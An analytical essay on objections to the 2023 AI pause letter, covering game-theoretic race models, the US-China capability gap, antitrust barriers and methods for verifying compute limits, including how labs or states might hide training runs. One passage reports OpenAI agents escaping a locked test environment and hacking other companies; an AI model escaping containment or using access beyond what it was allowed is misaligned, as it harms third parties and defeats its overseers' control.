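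Zvi's survey includes two other objections from people who took AI risk seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote about AI safety, worried that calling for a pause too early would make people less likely to listen to later warnings. This tactical objection is stronger the more someone expects to need a pause in the future. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, declined because she thought language models would not lead to human-level general AI and were drawing effort away from work that might. She therefore thought a pause that everyone kept could bring the dangerous kind of AI closer. Her objection is substantive, and it depends entirely on her forecast about language models.

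The table compares the main decliners, including Hinton. The last column is uncertain for two of them because the Center for AI Safety shows only part of its list at first.

| Person | Stated reason for not signing | Date of statement | Employer in spring 2023 | Signed the extinction statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Others would carry on, and AI is too useful to stop | May 2023 | Google until May, then none | Yes |
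| Demis Hassabis | Six months wouldn't help; the whole world would have to stop, and nobody would monitor it | Published March 2026 | Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Too little technical nuance; safety standards matter more than a fixed period | April and May 2023 | OpenAI | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | None known from 2023 | None | Anthropic | Yes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Six months was far too little | March 2023 | MIRI | Not among the names shown first |
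| Sameer Singh | Too little about concrete dangers and practical plans | Spring 2023 | University of California, Irvine | Not among the names shown first |
| LessWrong commenter | Wanted the pause, but not the promised protocols or the government moratorium | Spring 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |

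## Whether rivals would have kept training

Hinton and Hassabis both doubted that other developers would stop. The argument is that a pause makes AI safer only if all the leading developers join, and some would refuse. Those who paused would then lose ground to those who carried on, who are probably less careful. If this is right, a pause is useless at best, and at worst it leaves the most powerful AI with less careful developers.

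A six-month pause needs only the developers who could build a model stronger than GPT-4 before it ends, not all of them. A company two years behind OpenAI could have trained at full speed for those six months without passing GPT-4, so its refusal would not have mattered. But one holdout among the few capable developers can undermine the pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that a lab pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

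No lab paused, so the prediction that some would refuse looks safe in hindsight. Felstead thinks the labs kept training because none could be confident that the others would pause too. Max Tegmark, who co-founded FLI and organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause, but "no company can pause alone". He named none of them, and his own hopes for a pause may have influenced how he understood them. If he was right, each lab kept training partly because it expected the others to, and the prediction was partly self-fulfilling.

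The claim that rivals are less careful is the hardest to check. Felstead notes that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep training. At most one lab can be the most careful. A lab could also justify continuing if it believed only that it was more careful than whichever lab would overtake it, but it is not a neutral judge of that either.

### A game with two developers

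Labs that want to pause but distrust each other will behave like labs that would rather race, at least until someone offers them a deal. A small game shows the difference between the two cases. Two labs, A and B, each decide whether to pause or train without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for Lab A, and Lab B's preferences mirror Lab A's.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B trains |
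|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lab A trains** | 3 | 1 |

Lab A prefers a shared pause to any other outcome. Training while Lab B pauses gives Lab A a lead but carries more risk, so it scores 3. Lab A scores 1 if both labs train and 0 if it pauses while Lab B trains.

Let p be the probability, in Lab A's opinion, that Lab B will pause. The average value of each choice is then:

- Pausing: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
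- Training: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

A lab does at least as well by pausing as by training when 4p ≥ 1 + 2p, or p ≥ 1/2, where p is the probability it assigns to the other lab pausing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If each lab thinks the other is more likely than not to pause, both pause, and neither has a reason to cheat because cheating would lower its payoff from 4 to 3. If each expects the other to train, both train, and neither can do better by stopping alone.

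Now suppose that Lab A most wants to be the only lab training, perhaps because of the profits, so the 3 becomes a 5. Training is now worth 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is always 1 more than pausing, so Lab A should train even if it is certain that Lab B will pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs train and get 1 each, although each would get 4 if both paused.

Assurance doesn't help here, but a penalty can. If training brings an expected penalty of F, Lab A compares 4p with 1 + 4p − F, so pausing is at least as good as training once F reaches 1. F is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty must be at least 4. Penalties also reduce the trust that a lab needs in the assurance game. With F at one half, Lab A will pause if it sees a one-in-four chance that Lab B will.

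These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how bad it is to fall behind. If the 0 in the assurance game is replaced with −10, for a lab that thinks a rival's lead would be a disaster, that lab needs to be about 92 percent sure the other lab will pause before it pauses too. Its chief executive could prefer a shared pause to every other outcome and still turn down nearly every offer of one.

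What a rival could do with a few months' lead therefore matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely explain what China could do with it. He argues that a lead matters when it gives one side a specific ability that the other can't counter, such as cyberattacks that nobody can detect. Military drones need factories, minerals and engineers as well as a good model. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but on his account a slightly better model in Beijing would be closer to the 0 than to the −10.

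### Which game the decliners described

Journalists usually describe the race between AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the term by saying that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but that a lab or country slowing alone risks defeat. That is also true of games in which each lab would rather pause if the others did. A prisoner's dilemma further requires that a lab would rather train while the others pause than pause with them. People who worry about extinction have good reason not to prefer that, because being first would not save a company that lost control of its AI.

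Hassabis's words fit the assurance game fairly well, because somebody who asks who else would have stopped is afraid of being the only one to stop. But his argument about hardware piling up implies that he would not have valued a long pause at 4 even if everybody had joined it.

Hinton's view is harder to classify. He thought nobody would gain from an AI takeover, which suggests an assurance game. But he said China would carry on because AI is so useful, and a country that had all those benefits to itself might well value them at 5. He may have thought that governments *ought* to see an assurance game but would act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

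Altman hardly mentioned the race argument when he explained why he didn't sign. Amodei gave no explanation at the time, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. For someone who thinks that, the payoff of 4 for a shared pause is much too high, and neither game describes the choice.

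Companies' statements about their intentions don't settle the question either. Felstead quotes a June 2026 statement in which Anthropic said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A lab in an assurance game would say this sincerely, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also benefit from saying it, since it gains most if the others stop while it keeps training. That is presumably why Anthropic's offer depends on verification. Telling the two kinds of lab apart would require observing one that was sure its rivals had stopped, and no frontier lab has been in that position.

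A lab can evidently stop training alone for a while, so Tegmark's claim that no company can pause alone is too sweeping. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI did this to deal with its own security problem and could expect to resume soon, so it risked much less than a lab that stops until the whole industry is ready.

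### How far behind the others were in 2023

By Zvi's count, at most four labs could have beaten GPT-4 in time, and the game shows why such a small number helped. If any one lab can spoil the pause, each needs at least an even chance that the other three will all keep it. If those three decide independently, each must be about 79 percent likely to pause. With ten rivals, the figure rises to about 93 percent.

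In response to the worry about other countries, the Future of Life Institute wrote two days after publishing the letter that "a six-month pause is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". It gave no numbers, but later measurements allow a rough check. A lab that was seven months behind and kept up its usual pace while the leaders paused for six months would end up one month behind. It would overtake them only if it had started less than six months behind.

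Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's measure, which combines many tests into one scale. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. These figures cover the whole period, not just the spring of 2023, but other evidence suggests the gap was wide then. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American models 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese ones in May 2023, depending on the test, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

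FLI was probably right about China. Hinton's remark that China "would just get a big lead" does not apply to a six-month pause, because Chinese labs would have spent most or all of that time catching up with the American labs. It applies much better to a long or permanent stop.

The calculation also assumes that the followers' pace doesn't depend on the leaders'. If Chinese engineers learned a lot from studying American models, they would have slowed down once there was nothing new to study. But customers and investors might have moved to whoever was still improving. American labs would have lost less than six months, since the letter let them continue other research, buy chips and prepare their next training runs.

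FLI's answer has two weaknesses. It doesn't address Google or Anthropic, which were close enough to OpenAI that their refusal to pause would have mattered. Also, a rival can do harm by narrowing the leader's lead, even without catching up. A leader seven months ahead can spend some time on safety when it reaches a dangerous stage and still stay ahead, but a leader one month ahead probably can't. If the most dangerous models were still some years away in 2023, using up the lead at the GPT-4 stage might have been a mistake even if no rival overtook OpenAI.

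### The gap in late 2026

The number of leading AI labs in the United States has not grown much. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, who counted "at least five frontier AI labs" in March 2026. The change has been larger in China, but people disagree about how large.

Stanford's AI Index says that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have swapped the lead several times since early 2025. According to Business Today (2026), the index put Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. Epoch AI disagrees and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The Decoder reports that CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, rated DeepSeek V4 about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight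 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 was then the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, and CAISI thought the gap was widening.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the gap is measured. A 2.7 percent difference in score may take a month or a year to make up, depending on how fast scores are rising. The choice of tests also matters. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did worse in private testing than its developer's report suggested. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and published results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

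Four to eight months seems the most reasonable estimate of China's lag in 2026. That is close to Epoch AI's average for the whole period, so the common claim that the United States has lost a vast lead is exaggerated. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that China went from as much as five years behind to just a few months, but five years is far more than Epoch AI has measured at any time since 2023. Even so, FLI's answer would be weaker today, because six months could use up the whole American lead and some of the competition no longer depends on any one company. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.

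Chinese developers have closed some of the gap by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models. It is unclear how much of the gap distillation has closed.

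Distillation supports the race argument in one way and weakens it in another. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that it lets a follower advance with fewer of the advanced chips that the United States is trying to keep out of China. That makes a lead harder to hold. But a developer that relies on American models would have less to copy if the Americans stopped improving them. It could keep closing in on the last model released before the pause, but would have to advance beyond it mostly on its own. China would therefore gain less from an American pause if its developers depended heavily on distillation.

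A narrow lead is also a reason to slow down without stopping, an approach people in the field began to call pacing in 2026. A lab that worked at two-thirds of its normal speed for six months would give up two months of its lead instead of six. Amodei makes this argument about an international speed limit on AI that improves itself, writing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety (quoted in ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). In the game, slowing down raises the payoff of 0 that a lab gets when it holds back alone, but it also gains less time than a full pause.

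### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Even if the American labs had trusted each other in 2023 and wanted to pause together, their lawyers might have told them not to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop making new products.

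Safety may not be much of a defense against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who aren't their customers. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out, with triple damages at stake.

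The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange a pause. If each lab decides for itself to stop, even under heavy public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. The risk is highest if the labs sign a contract promising each other to stop. It is somewhere in between if each lab signs separately with an outside auditor who tests the models and tells the labs when to pause. Felstead notes that commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but also help prove that the competitors had an agreement.

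Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle in a prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance game. Labs in an assurance game might only need to make separate public announcements, as long as they believed each other. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty for breaking the pause, and private companies can hardly arrange one without the kind of contract that courts condemn. A law requiring everyone to stop would solve the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. FLI had asked for this if the labs couldn't arrange a pause quickly. Antitrust is therefore an objection to the voluntary part of the letter's request, and the decliners didn't give it as a reason in 2023.

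On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed an antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they rely almost entirely on executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret minutes. They treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They also cite Amodei's statement that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. If a court agrees with them, even separate announcements will look legally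 riskier than Felstead supposed.

The companies have had trouble getting an antitrust exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, but the plaintiffs say Congress has enacted no such exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning building a barrier against new competitors, according to the headline of another Law360 article, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

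That suspicion has some basis, since an agreement to slow down would suit whoever is ahead when it starts. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, and one noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many of them wanted the agencies to publish guidance or answer companies' questions in advance. The competition lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing information is easier than limiting output, and by April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were pooling what they knew about Chinese distillation of their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

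### Pausing first to show that one is serious

Some people think the way to find out what China would do is for American developers to pause first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, made this case on 1 December 2026 in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, he thinks American developers should start again, going as slowly as they can without losing, while the United States looks for ways to slow China down.

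The race argument depends on the rival's choice being fixed, and Lifland's proposal is meant to change that choice. In the game above, the labs chose without seeing each other. If Lab A instead pauses first and Lab B can see it, Lab B's response depends on its payoffs. In the assurance game, Lab B gets 4 by pausing and 3 by training, so it pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 4 by pausing and 5 by training, so it trains. Lab A doesn't know which kind of rival it has. If both labs would otherwise keep training and get 1 each, pausing first is worth the risk when Lab A thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that Lab B has the assurance payoffs, compared with the even chance it needed when neither lab could see the other's choice.

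This depends on being able to resume training. Someone who thinks that falling behind would be worth −10 would need odds of nearly four in five before going first, unless they could resume in time to avoid the worst. A country with a lead can do that, but the size of its lead limits how long it can wait for an answer. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, which is why he wants a treaty and not just a pause.

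The signal also has to involve a sacrifice, because any government would be glad to look serious without making one. Lifland's group estimates that delaying the first stage of a training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Chinese officials would have little reason to be impressed by that. Stopping all AI research and development would be much more convincing, but the country that stopped would also lose much more if China ignored the signal.

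Chinese leaders might also misread a pause. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A pause could calm that fear, or they could see it as a trick by companies training in secret.

In 2023, a lead of about seven months would have let American labs pause for six months and stay ahead. But FLI's letter was addressed to companies, and a pause by a few of them would have been little evidence of what the American government intended. Chinese labs also could not have responded to a pause without knowing that OpenAI and Google had really stopped.

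## Whether anyone could have checked that labs had stopped

Hassabis asked who would have monitored a pause, and Hinton thought nobody could know whether a company or country was working on AI in secret. FLI wanted the pause to be "verifiable" but did not say how it could be verified. This mattered because a lab that will pause only if its rivals pause needs some evidence that they have.

If the letter had set a limit on training compute, a verifier would have had to establish that no covered developer was doing a training run above it. That is harder than proving that one was, because finding no forbidden run in one data center doesn't rule out a run in another.

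*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into smaller claims to check. Developers first declare which large clusters of chips they own and what the chips are doing. The verifier then has to confirm that the declared work is real and within the rules, that the known clusters aren't also doing undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden cluster. Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest check, so one poor check can make the whole system fail.

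How hard it is to verify a pause also depends on who might cheat. A government can order its intelligence service to hide a project, while an American company has employees who can quit and reveal it, and suppliers whose invoices record what it bought. FLI addressed its letter to AI labs, but most later research on verification assumes that the cheater is a government.

### The evidence that existed in 2023

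Existing chip sales records would have helped show who could carry out a large training run. Data-center operators bought most of the specialized chips, and fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make them efficiently. But no government kept a directory of who owned each chip. Shavit (2023) noted in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of these chips, and that governments might be unable to find many of them.

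Electricity meters existed too, but data centers would have kept running during a pause. OpenAI could have gone on answering ChatGPT's users, and a power bill doesn't show whether the chips are doing that or training a new model. Baker and colleagues think that overall measurements such as power use might distinguish the two, but are too coarse to fully answer any of the verifier's questions. More detailed readings from sensors attached to the chips could reveal more, but in 2025 that method still had unsolved technical problems. Data centers also used more than 80 percent of their electricity for work other than AI, according to a 2024 estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

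Cloud providers' records would have been more useful. A provider charges for chips by the hour, so it knows roughly how many a customer used and for how long, and it would be very unlikely to miss 20,000 chips running for three months. But in 2023 these were private business records, and the provider was not always neutral. Google trained models in its own data centers, and OpenAI used those of Microsoft, its largest investor. Scher and Thiergart note that President Biden's executive order on AI may have required large providers to report where their AI data centers were, but he signed it on 30 October 2023, a month after a six-month pause would have ended.

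Data centers also held records that an inspector could have read in 2023. Operators log which jobs run on which machines, and developers save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a crash. But nobody had the right to send an inspector, and an operator could have edited the logs beforehand. An inspector can catch a false log by rerunning short stretches of the training and comparing the results with the saved copies. Researchers published such a method, called proof-of-learning, in 2021, but others had found ways to fool it by the time of the letter.

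In principle, a chip with a secret key built into it could sign a record of what it has run, so that its owner couldn't alter the record without making the signature invalid. By 2023, Nvidia's newest chips had some of the security features this requires, but many of the chips already in use lacked them, and nobody had built a working system with them. Such features also have a poor record against determined attackers. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020.

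The remaining possibility was that staff would report a secret run. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 credits 287 people, not counting Microsoft's engineers. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the run, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94 percent. If only 20 people knew, it would be about 18 percent, though 20 people could hardly have trained such a model in 2023. The real chance may be lower, because colleagues tend to keep quiet for the same reasons, such as loyalty or valuable shares. An employee could have gone to a journalist or a regulator in 2023, but no program existed to protect or reward anyone who reported a breach of a pause. Baker and colleagues consider such programs fairly simple and ready to use.

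### Hiding a run the size of GPT-4's

The size of a training run determines how much there is to hide. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is still about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before 2023, does about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large run, which is roughly 40 percent of its top speed. Ninety days have 7.8 million seconds, so the number of chips needed is:

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 21,600

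The table compares this with a run ten times larger. It bases power use on Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, the A100's successor. An A100 draws less, so the table's power figures are somewhat too high.

| | Run the size of GPT-4's | Run ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| A100s needed for 90 days | 21,600 | 216,000 |
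| A100s needed for 180 days | 10,800 | 108,000 |
| Power for the 90-day run | 26 megawatts | 260 megawatts |
| Sites needed, with 5,000 chips at each | 5 | 44 |

A state could probably hide the smaller run. Scher and Thiergart think a state could conceal a cluster of 5,000 chips, which uses about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a few more would not stand out. The larger run would be much harder to hide, though Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could still find a few hundred megawatts in secret. The state would also need 216,000 chips, which is more than 5 percent of the nearly 4 million data-center processors that Nvidia shipped in 2023, according to an estimate cited by Baker and colleagues.

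A company would have struggled to buy and house 216,000 chips without its suppliers, landlord and local utility noticing. But a lab could have cheated in April 2023 without a secret building, by using a known cluster and claiming that the chips were serving customers. To check a pause among the leading labs, a verifier would mostly have had to find out what known machines were doing. That would have needed cloud records, logs and conversations with staff, and satellite photographs would have been little help.

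A model's release could also have revealed that a lab had trained it during the pause, but only well after the training was done. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it. A lab that trained in secret could have waited until a few months after the pause to release its model, and then claimed to have started training on the day the pause ended.

### Shavit's proposal of March 2023

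In the same month as FLI's letter, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, published a detailed three-part plan for checking large training runs. Software on each chip would save a snapshot of part of the model at random moments, along with a digital fingerprint that the owner couldn't change. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, including the data and settings, and would have to be able to show which run produced each snapshot. Governments would track chips from the factory onward and keep a directory of their owners, so inspectors would know which chips to ask for.

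Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because a large run uses so many that a random sample will probably include one. Suppose that a share q of the chips is working on a forbidden run. Shavit's example has each chip save a snapshot every ten days on average, so after 30 days the chance that a chip holds at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95 percent. A randomly chosen chip therefore exposes the run with probability 0.95q, and the chance that n inspections all miss it is:

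(1 − 0.95q)ⁿ

If a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 21,600 of them, inspecting about ten of its chips gives a 90 percent chance of catching it. If inspectors had to search among 4 million chips worldwide, they would need to examine about 450 for the same chance.

These figures are optimistic, because they assume that every chip is in the directory and runs the software. Shavit also considered a harder case, in which the world has 10 million chips and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is spread over a year on about a hundred very fast ones. Inspectors would then have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

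The main obstacles are therefore technical, rather than the number of inspectors. Shavit had no reliable way to detect a forged training record, and left that problem to later research. The same chips also run climate models and other permitted work, and the software can't easily distinguish these uses from training, so owners would be able to exempt some of their chips. Snapshots taken before a run crosses the limit don't show a violation, so Shavit promises to catch only runs of at least twice the permitted size, and a lab training a model slightly larger than GPT-4 could have escaped detection.

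The plan also requires new software on chips worldwide and a directory that several governments trust. Shavit presented it as a design with open problems, and no one could have had it running by April 2023.

### Proposals for checks between governments

Later proposals try to rely less on new technology, or to have the missing parts ready in time. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace technology. Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in a country's data centers and installing cameras to make sure none leave, but only if the country lets them in. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten methods and gives an example of how a cheat might evade each one, which is a good reason to use several at once.

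Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two use separate devices that record the data passing between chips or measure their power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They think these human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until engineers make much more progress. Precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every AI chip in a data center.

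Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give the clearest estimate of when verification would be possible. They rate rules on data-center computation as unverifiable if countries adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies use AI for secret work. An agreement that left out military computers might be verifiable sooner.

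They also propose a way around secrecy, since neither companies nor armies will show their models to a rival. As a data center works, its equipment produces short fingerprints of the data and code. The owner later brings the originals to a neutral data center that both sides have inspected. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints and test whether the work followed the rules, and only the verdict leaves the building. Harack and colleagues think that with a focused effort, engineers might design and install the necessary network devices within months, while new features inside the chips would take years to spread.

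MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, has drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits training compute, tracks AI chips and checks how their owners use them. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

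By 2026 some of this work was being tested on hardware. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system that engineers could add quickly to existing data centers. Devices on the network record what the chips exchange, and each side then repeats some of the work on computers it trusts and compares the results, so the two governments don't need a single machine they both trust. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot of such a system on one rack of Nvidia chips. A second company, Lucid Computing, is testing similar tools against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. The published results include failures as well as successes. Amodo makes these tools and has an interest in promoting them, and its pilot was far smaller than a frontier training run, which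 uses many thousands of chips, while a rack holds at most a few dozen.

### What weakens a limit on compute

Even a perfect check on compute would have become less useful over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms roughly triple what a lab can get from each operation every year. At that rate, a lab that stayed under the limit during a six-month pause could have gained as much from better algorithms as from 70 percent more compute. By December 2026, three years and eight months after the letter, the gain would be more than fiftyfold. Matching the original GPT-4 would then take about 400 A100s running for 90 days instead of 21,600.

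A regulator can lower the limit as algorithms improve, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency do so. But a lower limit means inspecting more and smaller clusters. Baker and colleagues think no system could stop everyone from reaching a given ability forever, and that verification should instead monitor the most advanced models while others prepare defenses. That is easier because the developers with the most compute tend to stay ahead. It also suits a pause, which only has to hold for a while.

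Limits on compute also don't restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that progress would continue through better algorithms and data, and considers how inspectors might enforce a ban on certain kinds of research. One candidate is research on training models across scattered computers, because success would make the checks easier to evade.

Developers have made some progress in training models across several sites. Google trained its first Gemini models in more than one data center. Scher and Thiergart imagine a government splitting 100,000 H100s among 20 sites, and note that it could easily pay 30 percent more for the run. Inspectors looking for huge buildings would miss a run split this way. Shavit's method would still work, because it samples chips from a directory wherever they are, unless the sites used chips that were never in the directory.

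A limit on the main training run would miss reinforcement learning done afterward, in which the model attempts many tasks, such as programming problems, and its developers use the successful attempts to adjust it. This can make a model much more capable without another run on the scale of the first. A limit on total compute could include reinforcement learning, but inspectors would have trouble measuring that compute, because generating attempts looks a lot like answering customers. Shavit suggested that developers could commit to their training data before a run begins, which would make records harder to forge. This may not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training.

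Scher and Thiergart have a promising idea for telling training from ordinary use. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. Each group could still send text to customers, but the groups could not exchange the huge volumes of numbers that a normal training run requires. The limit might be less effective against reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts at tasks are often just text, although each group would still have to receive every new version of the model over the slow connections.

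These weaknesses would have mattered less in 2023 than they do now, because six months of improvements in algorithms would not have made inspection hopeless. The most serious gap was probably that OpenAI could have kept refining GPT-4 itself.

### Whether checking requires a surveillance state

Some people accept that verification is possible but think it would do more harm than good. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports a disagreement about this at a November 2026 conference. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

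Checking FLI's pause would have required inspectors to visit the data centers of a few companies, but they would have had no reason to look at anyone's laptop. Shavit deliberately leaves personal computers out of his system and calls policing them "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Calling such inspections a surveillance state would have been a great exaggeration, since nobody uses that term for the inspections that nuclear plant companies accept.

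Baker and colleagues worry that even limited inspections could leak trade secrets, slow down useful research and concentrate power. For example, chips that refuse to work without a license from the verifier would be a very effective check, but the verifier could use them to shut down a rival country's data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown. They also note that better lie detectors would make interviews with staff more reliable, but they don't recommend developing them, because of the potential for abuse.

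Hodak's warning applies much more strongly to a ban lasting decades. If a few hundred chips can do what once took 20,000, inspectors who want to keep AI from gaining a given ability have to watch far smaller clusters. Scher and Thiergart warn that people might eventually pool gaming computers to train large models, and that reducing this risk could seriously threaten privacy. A ban on research would be even more intrusive, since inspectors would need to know what scientists are working on.

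Hendrycks asked for a pause on only the largest training runs, which would spare small clusters. But as algorithms improved, runs below a fixed compute limit could produce increasingly capable models. Unless that progress slowed, a long pause would have to become either more intrusive or less effective, though this would hardly be a problem over six months.

### Whether a pause was verifiable in 2023, and whether it is now

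Nobody could have verified a worldwide pause in 2023. No government had a directory of chips, inspectors had no right to enter foreign data centers, and the technical tools were mostly ideas that could not have been built in six months. Hassabis thought a pause had to include China, and he was right that nobody could have monitored one that did.

A pause limited to the leading American labs would have been easier to check. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had agreed, outside auditors could have read cloud records, inspected logs and interviewed engineers in private. They would have had a good chance of finding a training run ten times the size of GPT-4's, which would have taken hundreds of people and a large part of a company's chips. Hinton's claim that AI work can always be hidden is therefore too strong for companies like these. Auditors would not have caught a careful lab that slightly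 exceeded the limit, or one that kept refining an existing model. The main obstacle to such an audit was that the labs had not agreed to let anyone in.

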